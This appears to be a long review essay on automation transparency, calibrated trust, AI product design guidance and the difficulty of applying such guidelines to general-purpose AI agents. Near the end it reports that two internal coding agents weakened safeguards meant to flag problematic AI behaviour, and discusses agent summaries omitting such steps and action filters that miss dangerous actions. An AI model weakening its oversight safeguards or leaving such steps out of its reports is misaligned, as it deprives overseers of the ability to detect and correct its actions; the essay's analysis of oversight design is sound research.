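In principle, students could use the charts to find the aid's mistakes. Suppose the first vehicle would take 30 minutes and the second 34, but rain on the first vehicle's path adds six minutes. If the aid leaves out the rain, it wrongly recommends the first vehicle, and the chart shows 30 minutes with no rain symbol. A student who compares the chart with the map can see that the symbol is missing.

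Students did better with the more transparent display on nearly every measure. They accepted more of the right advice, reached correct decisions faster, and reported a little less workload and more trust. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues also reported that students became better at telling right advice from wrong, and more biased towards agreeing with the aid. A rise in correct acceptances can produce both effects without any change in correct rejections. The invented figures below illustrate this for an aid that is right on 75 out of 100 missions.

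| | Less transparent display | More transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 75 | 60 | 67 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 25 | 18 | 18 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 85 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.42 | 1.83 |
| Bias (*c*), where lower means readier to agree | −0.13 | −0.33 |

Let *H* be the share of right advice a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and bias is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. If *H* rises while *F* stays the same, sensitivity rises and the bias score falls, which indicates a greater tendency to accept advice.

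The student in this example catches 18 of the 25 errors with either display, even though transparency improved her sensitivity and increased her bias. A designer who read only about her sensitivity might wrongly expect her to catch more errors, while one who read only about her bias might wrongly worry that she was accepting more bad advice.

Accepting more of the right advice is still a benefit because it reduces disuse. This benefit matters less in work where accepting wrong advice even once can do serious harm.

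Other experiments with similar tasks found much the same imbalance. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) found that people accepted 94% of right advice with a highly transparent display and 88% with a moderately transparent one. Transparency had no overall effect on how much wrong advice they rejected. In two related experiments that also studied time pressure and additional tasks, Tatasciore and others found that the gains from transparency came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice.

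Gegoff and colleagues also varied how reliable the aid was. With the moderately transparent display, people rejected more good advice from the less reliable aid, and the highly transparent display removed this problem. But with the highly transparent display, people using the more reliable aid caught a smaller share of its errors than people using the less reliable one. They may have looked at the display less carefully because the aid was usually right. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument about the effort of checking.

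Bhaskara and colleagues reported a worse result in 2021. According to a summary by Tatasciore and colleagues, people with a more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling it from right advice. A detailed display can therefore do harm even when everything it shows is accurate. This may be because people take the detail as a sign of careful work and don't examine it. Pilots in earlier research similarly followed advice more blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

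### Adding the aid's confidence

Tatasciore and colleagues also showed about half their students how confident the aid was in each recommendation. They told these students that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and each label appeared equally often. If the "somewhat confident" label had prompted students to examine the charts, confidence and transparency together should have worked better than either alone.

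Students who saw the labels were no more accurate overall than students who didn't, whichever display they used. But they did pay attention to the labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of both its wrong and its right advice.

Students could not have done better here simply by rejecting doubtful advice. The "somewhat confident" recommendations were right 60% of the time, and there were only two vehicles to choose from, so a student who always rejected those recommendations would have been right only 40% of the time. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, which found a benefit from confidence information, the aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do better just by disagreeing with it. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the conflicting results.

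A label that means "right 60% of the time" is useful mainly to people who then check the advice and can find the error. The more transparent display should have helped them find it, so it is disappointing that combining the labels with that display didn't help. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the labels might be more useful to people who are busy with another task and have to choose which advice to check.

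### Licensed crews, navigators and pilots

Most of these participants were students who had learned the task that day. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant.

The first two experiments were about automation that controls individual components, including controllers and interlocks. Interlocks block an action until certain conditions hold. This kind of automation can be hard to notice, so an operator who tries to start a pump and gets no response may think the pump has failed when an interlock is blocking it. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was hidden from pilots in a similar way. In the experiments, crews performed better when the displays showed what this automation was doing.

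In the remaining experiment, automation carried out the plant's procedures itself and had its own displays to show crews what it was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the same benefits, and they warned designers against assuming that transparency works for agents because it works for components. Current AI agents that carry out long tasks are more like this procedure automation than like an interlock.

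The difference may come from what the automation leaves people to do. A crew that can see an interlock still runs the plant, but with better information. If an agent runs the procedure, the crew has to supervise it, and a display does not by itself make supervision easier. Tatasciore and colleagues also point out that introducing transparency across a whole work system can change people's roles and teamwork in unexpected ways.

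But transparency helped supervisors in at least one other setting. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* collects work by van de Merwe and colleagues, who tested displays for ships that avoid collisions on their own. They first interviewed and observed navigators to find out what a supervisor needs to know, then built layers of information about the system's reasoning. In an experiment with 34 navigators, the display's transparency affected their situation awareness and performance, but not their mental workload. The interviews and observations may have been important, since a display that gives navigators the information they need is more likely to help them.

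Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) reach the least favourable conclusion in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They tested 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, in a simple simulation with four simultaneous tasks, such as tracking a target and managing fuel. Automation could take over some of the tasks when a model estimated that the pilot was overloaded. In half the sessions, the pilots saw a panel with their estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act.

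Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display raised workload, and that pilots understood more and better predicted what would happen next with the opaque one. They recommended opaque displays by default, with transparency available on demand. But the averages they reported support only part of this.

| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Workload as pilots rated it, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
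| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Comprehension score, out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Prediction score, out of 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The pilots rated their workload almost the same with both displays. With the transparent display, they multitasked more efficiently and were much better at predicting what would happen next. Only the comprehension result matches Vogl and colleagues' description. The claim about workload comes from a statistical test that combined ten measures. Such a test can show that two displays differ without showing which is better, and the measure that differed most, multitasking efficiency, favoured the transparent display. Unless the labels in the table of averages are reversed, the study is weak evidence that transparency increases workload.

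Comprehension seems to have depended more on whether pilots could decide if the automation took over a task. They scored 0.84 when they could, and 0.64 when it took over without their approval. This may be because one of the comprehension questions was which tasks had been automated, and pilots who had agreed to hand over a task would already know that.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues that gives better evidence that transparency can increase workload. People classified targets more accurately when they could see how accurate and uncertain the sensors were, but they also took longer to decide and had a higher workload. Most of the other experiments found no increase in workload, so the increase does not seem inevitable.

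### What the reviews found

Reviews of this research appear to reach conflicting conclusions. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally favourable trend, but results varied with the task and type of agent. Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a statistical analysis of several experiments' results in 2023. Tatasciore and colleagues cite both, along with a 2020 review by Bhaskara and others, as evidence that more transparency can help people use automation more accurately without taking longer or feeling more workload.

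Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies of task performance in one analysis. The results did not show that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies.

That is different from concluding that transparency has no effect. Suppose ten experiments of equal weight changed people's accuracy by 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 1, 0, −2, −4 and −7 percentage points. Two reviewers could summarise these results differently and both be correct. A reviewer who counts results would report a favourable trend, because accuracy rose in six experiments and fell in three. A reviewer who asks whether transparency helps on average would call the data inconclusive, because the average gain is two points with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 6.

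An average is also of limited use to someone designing a particular display. It would help more to know why one display raised accuracy by ten points and another lowered it by seven.

Many of the experiments also come from two research groups, so they are not fully independent. Jessie Chen, who led the work on the SAT model, co-authored the vehicle-planning, squad-robot and RoboLeader studies. Shayne Loft co-authored Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 experiment and the studies by Tatasciore, Gegoff and their colleagues. Each group has tended to use similar tasks across several experiments, so a pattern that many studies seem to confirm could be due to a feature of the task.

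### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree most about whether people catch more of a system's mistakes.

| Experiment | Effect of transparency on rejecting wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Best with the fullest display |
| Wright and colleagues, reason only | Rose from 46% to 81% |
| Wright and colleagues, reason and its age | 56%, compared with 46% for no reason |
| Gegoff and colleagues | No overall change |
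| Tatasciore and colleagues | No change |
| Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) | Fell |

How easily people could check the advice probably explains part of this. RoboLeader's reason was a few words long, and participants could compare it with one message from the commander. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, a student had to look across several charts for a missing symbol or a wrong number, then work out whether it changed the answer, because on some missions the aid made an error but still recommended the better vehicle. A missing symbol is also harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

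Confirming good advice took less effort. If the recommended vehicle looked best on the chart, on the map and to the student herself, she could accept it quickly and with more confidence. This would explain why students became faster and accepted more correct advice without catching more errors.

The effect of additional information also depends on what people can see without it. Students with the less transparent display in that experiment still had the map and all the original figures, so they could work out the answer themselves. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, people knew nothing about the hazards on the alternative route, and the agent's reason gave them some of that information. The reason made little difference once they had a map of both routes. Designers deciding what to add to a screen should therefore start with what the operator can't already see.

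The type of work also affects the result. The clearest improvements came when people had to accept or reject a specific proposal, which gave them a reason and a moment to read the explanation. Crews supervising the procedure agent did not have such a proposal to judge each time, and the aviators' panel was about when the automation would act, which they could not compare with any advice. But the navigators were also supervising and did benefit, so the type of work explains only some of the results.

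The results don't divide neatly by expertise either. Licensed crews benefited from seeing component automation but did not show the same benefits with a procedure agent, and students did well in some experiments and badly in others. Experts probably need less explanation to recognise a wrong answer. But they also know more facts that could contradict a system's reasoning, which makes its stated reasons more useful to them.

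Whether a fuller display is worth having can depend on how much time the operator has. Suppose a better display helps the dispatcher make seven more right decisions in every 100 but adds five seconds to each. If she plans 40 trips a day, she loses less than four minutes and avoids nearly three mistakes. With the same delay, a pilot who has two seconds to decide whether to abandon a takeoff would lose the chance to act. Tatasciore and colleagues advise care with transparency where decisions are urgent, and they cite the work on ship navigation as an example. Wright and colleagues' simulation paused while people decided, so its results may not hold for an operator whose convoy keeps moving.

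## How were the guidelines taken up in design guidance for AI products?

Guidance for AI products kept much of Lee and See's advice about what to show people. It mostly dropped their advice to simplify algorithms, and it reduced operator training to tips for new users. Microsoft and IBM tested whether designers could understand and apply their guidance, but not whether people rely on products more appropriately when designers follow it.

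### What carried over and what faded

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out 18 guidelines from Microsoft for products with AI features, such as email filters and voice assistants. A shorter article with the same title (Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson, 2019) presents them to working designers. Google's People + AI Guidebook has a chapter, *Explainability + Trust*, on how far users should trust an AI system and how to explain its output. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) gives six principles from IBM for systems that produce text, images, code or music, with four strategies for each.

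| Lee and See's item | Amershi and colleagues | Google's chapter | Weisz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for appropriate trust | No separate guideline | Help users calibrate their trust | Design for appropriate trust and reliance |
| Show past performance | Make clear how well the system works | Show confidence, and examples it handles well and badly | Explain how well it performs different tasks |
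| Show the process through intermediate results | Make clear why the system did what it did | Give partial explanations | Show sources or the model's reasoning |
| Simplify the algorithm | None | None | None |
| Show purpose and range of applications | Make clear what the system can do | Explain what the system optimises for and where its data fall short | Explain capabilities and limitations |
| Train operators | None | Leaves introducing users to the system to another chapter | Teach effective use through tutorials and examples |
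| Evaluate human-like features | None directly; "Match relevant social norms" is the nearest | None | Make clear when users are dealing with an AI |

These similarities don't show that the companies took the items from Lee and See. Amershi and colleagues condensed 168 recommendations from industry guidelines, public articles and research papers. Google's discussion of calibrated trust doesn't mention Lee and See, and Weisz and colleagues don't cite them.

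Microsoft's guidelines include a weaker version of the advice on past performance, which is to help users understand how often a system may make mistakes. Amershi and colleagues illustrate this with a music service that introduces its suggestions with "we think you'll like". A listener can infer from this phrase that the service is sometimes wrong, but not how often.

Google comes closer to the original guidelines with its example of an imaginary app that identifies plants. The app could show users sets of photographs that it tends to get right and sets that it tends to get wrong, so that they can see how its performance depends on the situation. Google also suggests stating that the app categorises images "with 80% confidence on average". This is a poor substitute for a record of the app's performance, because an app that averages 80% confidence might be right only 65% of the time.

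Under all three sets, designers should explain why a system gave a particular answer, but a short reason can be enough. One of Microsoft's examples is a navigation app that labels its suggestion "Fastest Route". The label shows the app's current goal, which would help a driver who wanted to avoid tolls. But it wouldn't let her check whether the route was the fastest, as estimated times for each road might.

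None of the sets includes a guideline to simplify the algorithm, perhaps because interface designers often don't choose the model behind the interface. Weisz and colleagues acknowledge that their principles don't help designers decide which model to use or when its performance is good enough. Google recommends simplifying the explanation instead, by leaving out whatever is unknown, too complex or not useful. The lack of a guideline on simplifying the algorithm may not matter much, since the apartment-price experiments gave little reason to think people are better at correcting a simple model's mistakes.

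Training probably received less attention because the audience changed. Lee and See wrote about operators whose employers could send them on a course, whereas someone who downloads an app gets a tutorial at most. One of Weisz and colleagues' examples of teaching users is a newsletter with tips for writing prompts, the instructions people type into a chatbot. A user could learn to write good prompts without learning which questions the chatbot gets wrong.

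Amershi and colleagues dropped a recommendation to establish that a bot isn't human, because it applied to only one kind of product. Five years later, Weisz and colleagues returned to human-like features, warning that a human name, an avatar, the word "I" or an animated typing bubble can each give users the impression of talking to a person. They ask designers to make clear when users are dealing with an AI. This advice is easier to follow than Lee and See's advice to evaluate such features carefully, but it doesn't require designers to find out how the features affect reliance.

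The Microsoft guidelines also cover matters that Lee and See's main list left out. For example, they recommend making the system's suggestions easy to dismiss and its mistakes easy to correct, which reduces the harm from trusting it too much. They also recommend telling users when the system changes. One product did this with pop-ups about new features, but users also need to know where a new version does worse, as the example of the updated routing aid showed.

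### Deciding what to tell users

Google gives the most detailed advice on confidence displays, and much of it fits the experimental evidence. It suggests leaving confidence out if it wouldn't affect what the user does, since few people would act differently at 85.8% than at 87%. If designers group confidence into levels such as high, medium and low, they should tell users what to do at each level. They can also show several possible answers instead of a number, which encourages users to use their own judgement when the system is unsure.

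Google also recommends giving more explanation when mistakes would have serious consequences. A navigation app might not need to explain its arrival time for a daily commute, but it could tell someone driving to the airport that its traffic data refresh only every hour. This message resembles the information about the age of data that made decisions worse in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment. The driver might do better with a message that stated the consequence, such as "accidents in the past hour may be missing".

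The chapter is less convincing on how to test a display. It tells designers to help users calibrate their trust, but then suggests research to find out whether showing confidence "increases trust" and makes decisions easier. One of its sample questions for users is what would increase their trust in a recommendation. If a team chose a display based on the answers, without also counting how many wrong recommendations users rejected, it could easily pick one that made people trust bad advice.

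### How Microsoft and IBM tested their guidance

Amershi and colleagues developed their guidelines in four phases. They grouped the 168 recommendations into 35 concepts and removed those that were too vague (such as "build trust"), too specific or not about AI. Eleven members of the team then looked for examples of the remaining 20 in 13 products or features. They merged or dropped guidelines that rarely applied. They merged one of these, informing users when to take control, into a broader guideline about limiting a service when the system is uncertain. This was a significant loss for appropriate reliance, because a system can limit what it does without telling users that they need to step in.

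In the third phase, 49 practitioners of human-computer interaction each examined an AI feature in one of 20 popular products. They spent about an hour looking for cases where the product followed or violated each of the 18 guidelines. After Amershi and colleagues removed duplicates and misunderstandings, there were 785 responses:

| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| Product follows the guideline | 313 |
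| Product violates it | 277 |
| In between | 89 |
| Guideline does not apply | 106 |

The practitioners found at least one example of every guideline in almost every product category, which is good evidence that the guidelines are relevant. Products commonly made clear what they could do, but often not how well they worked or why they had acted as they did. For example, one practitioner complained that a navigation app always called its suggestion the "best route" without giving its criteria. The number of examples doesn't measure how often products comply, though, because the researchers asked for examples of both following and violating the guidelines, and paid more for examples with screenshots.

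The study also showed that designers easily confuse different kinds of information. A designer might, for example, list a product's features and think she has told users how reliable it is. The original wording of the guideline about what a system can do led designers to confuse it five times with the guideline about how well the system does it, and eight times with the one about why the system acted. The researchers reworded all three in parallel and had experts evaluate the changes.

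Weisz and colleagues adapted this method for generative AI. They asked 18 design practitioners at IBM to examine nine commercial products, and the practitioners found 286 examples of the principles in use. Four practitioners thought the principle on appropriate trust and reliance was irrelevant to the image or music generator they had examined, because over-reliance seemed less of a concern in creative work. The researchers kept the principle and added risks that apply to creative work, such as poor quality and bias.

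Two IBM product teams then used the principles in 90-minute workshops and came up with 102 design ideas. Some participants said the exercise had exposed blind spots or produced ideas they could add to their plans. Weisz and colleagues also cite a study of how practitioners use Google's guidebook. In that study, Yildirim and colleagues found that the guidebook improved AI literacy within the practitioners' organisation and helped designers argue for users' needs.

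This is useful evidence about designers, who can't apply guidance that they find confusing or irrelevant. But nobody in these tests had to decide whether to accept an AI's answer. A designer could follow the advice to explain every answer and still produce explanations that help users as little as those in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

### What the guidance looked like in products

Weisz and colleagues recorded how several products handled these points in 2023. ChatGPT's introduction screen listed things it could do, such as answering questions and writing code, and warned that it might give inaccurate information. Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, had a similar warning below the text box. These features match the guidelines about showing what a system can do and how well, but a warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help users find the wrong ones.

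Bard also listed sources for some answers, which fits the guideline about explaining why. Listing a source is more useful than a general warning because a reader can open it and check whether it supports the answer.

Bard also offered several drafts of the same answer. Weisz and colleagues present this as a way of adding friction, which slows people down so that they think before accepting something. If two drafts give different dates for a battle, the reader knows that at least one is wrong. Agreement between drafts is only weak evidence that they are right, as it is with agents built on the same model.

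Adobe disclosed that it had trained its image tool Generative Fill on stock images, openly licensed work and material whose copyright had expired. Weisz and colleagues treat this disclosure as a rationale for the tool's output. It would reassure an illustrator worried about copyright, but it wouldn't help her work out why the tool had drawn a hand with six fingers.

Weisz and others built a research prototype for translating computer code that had a more specific display. It highlighted the parts of the translation where the model had lower confidence. A programmer could start with those lines instead of reading every line equally carefully, provided that low confidence was a good guide to errors.

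### How people infer trustworthiness from cues

Users see far more than the information that designers intend as evidence, and two theories explain how they use what they see. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on trust in AI, summarises one that Schlicker and Langer proposed in 2021. People can't observe a system's trustworthiness, so they infer it from cues, such as an accuracy figure or a confident tone. How accurately they judge it depends on how well the cues reflect the system and how people use them.

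A simple calculation shows why both matter. Suppose a user judges several systems by a single cue, and nothing else connects her judgement to their quality. The correlation between actual and perceived trustworthiness is then the product of two others:

*r*(actual, perceived) = *r*(actual, cue) × *r*(cue, perceived)

A confidence score that tracks quality closely (0.9) but that the user barely uses (0.3) gives a result of 0.27. The length of an explanation gives the same result if it tracks quality poorly (0.3) but impresses her greatly (0.9). In the first case, the designer should make the score more prominent or teach people to use it. In the second, the designer should make the length less conspicuous, or vary it with the system's confidence so that it is informative.

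In *Six Guidelines for Trustworthy, Ethical and Responsible Automation Design*, Jelínek, Schlicker and de Visser (2025) cite Lee and See on calibrated trust and propose guidelines for making relevant cues available. They draw on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, including Paul Grice's principles of conversation. Broadly, Grice thought that a cooperative speaker says what is true, relevant and clear, and no more than the listener needs. By that standard, a routing aid that lists 40 road statistics but omits a bridge closure communicates badly, even if every statistic is correct.

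Jelínek and colleagues say that users should rely on a recommendation only when it is correct. This works as an ideal for designers but would be an unfair test of users, because relying on imperfect automation can be reasonable, as Lee and See noted.

### Who can fake a cue?

Schlicker and Langer explain how honest cues can mislead people, but a company can also choose cues to deceive them. Liao and Sundar (2022) address both problems in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, with a model that builds directly on Lee and See. In this model, performance becomes ability, purpose becomes benevolent intentions, and process becomes integrity of process. Cues about these can come from the system's output, information about how it works, or the way people interact with it, including its visual design.

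People may examine a cue carefully or rely on a rule of thumb. For instance, some assume that a system that explains itself must be capable, without considering what the explanation says. Liao and Sundar suggest making such shortcuts more reliable rather than eliminating them, because nobody can examine everything. People often give too much weight to their first impression, so designers could show performance figures when someone starts using a system.

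A doctor who trusts a diagnostic app more when it agrees with her has some justification, since her own opinion is informed. The same shortcut can mislead a patient, who may only be confirming a guess.

Liao and Sundar call a cue "warranted" if the company uses it truthfully, it reflects the system's actual qualities, and it leads the intended users to calibrate their trust well. To discourage deception, they recommend cues that take considerable resources to produce, such as comprehensive documentation, certification and a record of audits. The idea comes from signalling theory in biology, where a signal is reliable if only an animal with the advertised quality can spare the resources to produce it.

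However, an expensive cue prevents faking only if it costs more for a company with a bad system. Suppose winning users' trust is worth $1 million to a company, and an independent audit costs $200,000. A company with a poor system would also have to spend $2 million on repairs to pass, so only a company whose system already works has a reason to seek the audit. If a polished explanation display costs each company $200,000, both will buy it, and seeing one won't help users tell which system works.

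This makes parts of Liao and Sundar's ranking of cues questionable. They count a user-friendly explanation as more expensive than an accuracy figure, but a company with a bad system could pay for either. An accuracy figure that an outside tester has checked would be harder to fake than an explanation or an unchecked figure. Liao and Sundar accept that the relationship between expense and honesty needs more work, and that costly requirements could disadvantage small companies.

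### Purpose, process and performance in the clinic

Work on AI in medicine uses Lee and See's categories unusually directly. According to *Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design* (Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024), Benda and colleagues proposed in 2022 that clinicians could rely on AI appropriately if they knew a tool's purpose, its process for making recommendations and its performance in the given context.

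The words "in the given context" matter because the same tool's alerts can be right much more often in one setting than in another. Suppose a tool detects 90% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. In a specialist hospital where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it raises 180 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alerts are right. In a family practice where 20 of every 1,000 patients have it, the tool raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 16% are right. A family doctor who saw only the hospital's figures would trust the alerts far too much.

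It isn't yet clear how much such information improves care. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), including Benda, reviewed 45 studies of AI tools that support clinical decisions. The tools improved decisions in some cases but not others, and the reasons were often unclear.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that researchers may also be measuring the wrong things. Measures of trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task can be meaningful in simple situations, but they can miss ways that AI fails to benefit patients and ways that clinicians use it well. For example, a doctor might reject an AI's wrong diagnosis but order a useful test because of it. A count of correct rejections would not show that the AI's advice had helped. This is a good reason to measure more than reliance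 in a clinic, though a hospital would still need to know how often its doctors accept a wrong diagnosis.

### What designers do with the idea

Degachi and colleagues studied how designers approach appropriate trust. They held three workshops in Delft in December 2023 with 13 graduate students who were already working on AI projects. Eight had a background in industrial design and five in computing or other technical fields. After an introduction to appropriate trust, the students planned an AI system to help doctors and patients manage diabetes. They listed the people it would affect and mapped its development from first idea to maintenance.

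Their ideas fell into three groups. Some were about developing the system ethically, such as by protecting privacy and giving patients a say in the design. Others were about communicating trustworthiness by making the system's limits clear and letting people trace what happens to their data. The rest were about interaction, including a slider for choosing how much information to see and a way to report mistaken analyses.

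Only the ideas about communication closely resemble Lee and See's guidelines. The others may improve the product, but participants often defended them as ways to foster trust or to avoid too little of it. For example, controlling which data she shares might well make a patient trust the system more without helping her judge whether its advice on insulin was right. The workshops were small and nobody built the system, so they can't show how professional teams behave. But they suggest that designers can return to trying to increase trust even after an introduction to appropriate trust.

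## What makes the guidelines hard to apply to general-purpose AI?

The guidelines are hard to apply to general-purpose AI because Lee and See wrote them for automation with a fixed job, such as running a pump or steering a ship. An operator could watch such a machine for years, and a designer could fit most of what the operator needed to know on one screen. A general-purpose assistant has no single purpose to state, its developer may replace the underlying model at any time, and it can produce more in a day than its user can read.

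### A record that keeps changing

Past performance is a good guide only if the system has not changed and the next task resembles the earlier ones. Neither is safe to assume with current AI agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. An opinion of the agents formed in March would have been badly out of date by October.

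Success also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. For example, if half the tasks a team delegates are monitoring, where the agents succeed 79% of the time, and half are serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time, the overall success rate is 52%. If the team then keeps more of the serving code for itself, so that monitoring makes up three quarters of what it delegates, the overall rate rises to 65.5% with no change in the agents. A new colleague who saw that figure and delegated her serving code would still get what she wanted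 only a quarter of the time.

An average can also leave out how consistent a system is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Those five averaged 85.8% when a model got credit for a family only if it answered every variant correctly on every repetition.

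This matters most for long tasks, where one mistake can spoil the result. If a system gets each judgement right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 judgements in a job right is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. Real errors tend to cluster on certain kinds of question, so the chance could be much higher or lower for a particular job.

The test probably makes the models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions where a failure would look absurd given what else the models can do. But that contrast makes such failures hard for users to anticipate, because someone who has watched an assistant solve a difficult mathematics problem is unlikely to check whether it can count mugs.

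Users can't easily make up for this by keeping their own records. Suppose a dispatcher asks an assistant to plan ten routes and check one customs form each week. After eight weeks, the developer updates the model, and she has to start her records again. If 64 of the 80 routes were good, she can be fairly confident that the old model's true success rate on routes was between 70% and 88%. If it checked six of the eight forms correctly, its true success rate on forms could be anything from about 35% to 97%.

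Developers are in a better position because they can run the same tasks on every new version and publish the results for each kind of task. Some findings would be simple enough to show on a screen. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. A short reminder to check anything the assistant has read from a picture would therefore be more useful than an overall score, and might stay true through several updates.

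However, developers would have to keep replacing the tasks as models outgrew them, which would make versions harder to compare. A report from the evaluation organisation METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### More work than anyone can read

Lee and See wanted designers to show a system's intermediate results, which is reasonable when there are only a few. In the experiments where this worked best, the system showed a path through a maze or a reason a few words long. An agent that works for hours may read hundreds of files, run dozens of tests and abandon several plans.

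OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent activity per day, or about 46 hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who reviewed the logs ten times as fast as the agents produced them would still spend more than four and a half hours a day reading. More than two thirds of the researchers also had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, so they would have to keep track of several unrelated jobs.

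Skimming is risky because an error in one intermediate result can make the rest wrong. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. If a system displayed every step, a wrong sign would be included, but a reader would still have to find it.

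The best solution may be to give people something they can check without reading the log. OpenAI released formal versions of many of its proofs, which a computer can verify step by step. A mathematician then only needs to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem she cares about. Programmers can do something similar with tests they wrote before the agent started. But these checks work only when somebody can specify in advance what a correct result looks like, and nobody can write such a test for a market analysis or a literature review.

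Agents can also stop and ask a person before important steps. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had one specific proposal to judge and could still refuse it. In the earlier experiments, transparent displays helped people most with this kind of decision.

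This arrangement relies on the agent to stop in the right places. In October, OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. An agent's summary could easily omit a step like that, as a model's written reasoning can omit what led to its answer. Designers would do better to take the record of important actions, such as changed permissions and deleted files, from the software that carries them out.

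They could then filter this record by how much harm each action could do. Suppose a team's agents take 2,000 actions a day, ten of which could cause lasting damage. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would give a person about 29 actions to review. She could examine each one properly, but she wouldn't see the tenth dangerous action. The designer would have to tell her that the filter misses some, or she might treat an empty list as proof that nothing had gone wrong.

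### Companies that gain from being trusted

A company that sells an AI product usually decides what the display shows, and it usually earns more when people use the product more. Overtrust may eventually drive customers away, but the extra income comes first, and the mistakes may harm other people rather than the company. In the earlier example of a routing aid with a warm voice, a company that charged for each accepted recommendation would earn 19% more with the voice, even though the dispatcher would catch only half as many errors.

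The guidelines offer little protection against this, because a company can appear to follow most of them and still mislead people. *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, by Wall, Matzen and colleagues, reviewed 65 papers and identified nine common claims about how design choices affect trust. Several concern information that Lee and See wanted designers to show. Wall and colleagues call a display "trust junk" if designers use it to raise trust even though it has no meaningful connection to the model or data behind it. The table gives examples based on their paper.

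| What the designer adds | Helpful version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Past performance | How well the system does in different circumstances | Five stars for whichever product the company is promoting |
| Process | An explanation that helps users judge whether the result is sound | A false explanation with just enough detail to be convincing |
| Origin | Who developed the system and where its data came from | Logos of respected organisations that had nothing to do with it |
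| Controls | Settings that let users test how the system behaves | Settings that change only colours or the system's voice |
| Human-like features | A character that makes the system easier to use | A "friend" whose recommendations people accept without thinking |

Wall and colleagues cite research in which explanations that added no information improved trust as much as explanations that did. They also suggest that a false explanation may be easier to design than a true one. Real models are complicated, so an honest designer may struggle to find a level of detail that people can follow. A dishonest designer can avoid this problem by making up whatever sounds best.

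Honest designers can accidentally produce much the same display as dishonest ones. Wall and colleagues imagine an online "AI Broker" that recommends insurance policies and shows its success rate, its reasoning, its uncertainty and the sources of its data. Most customers won't want to study all this, so they may go by the simplest item, such as a star rating based on similar customers. A dishonest company would rig the rating, but a well-meaning designer might include it because everyone understands stars, and not notice that customers have stopped reading everything else.

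Being open about uncertainty can put a company at a disadvantage. People usually report more trust in models with high stated performance and in results with high stated certainty, so showing uncertainty truthfully may lower trust overall without helping people tell good answers from bad ones.

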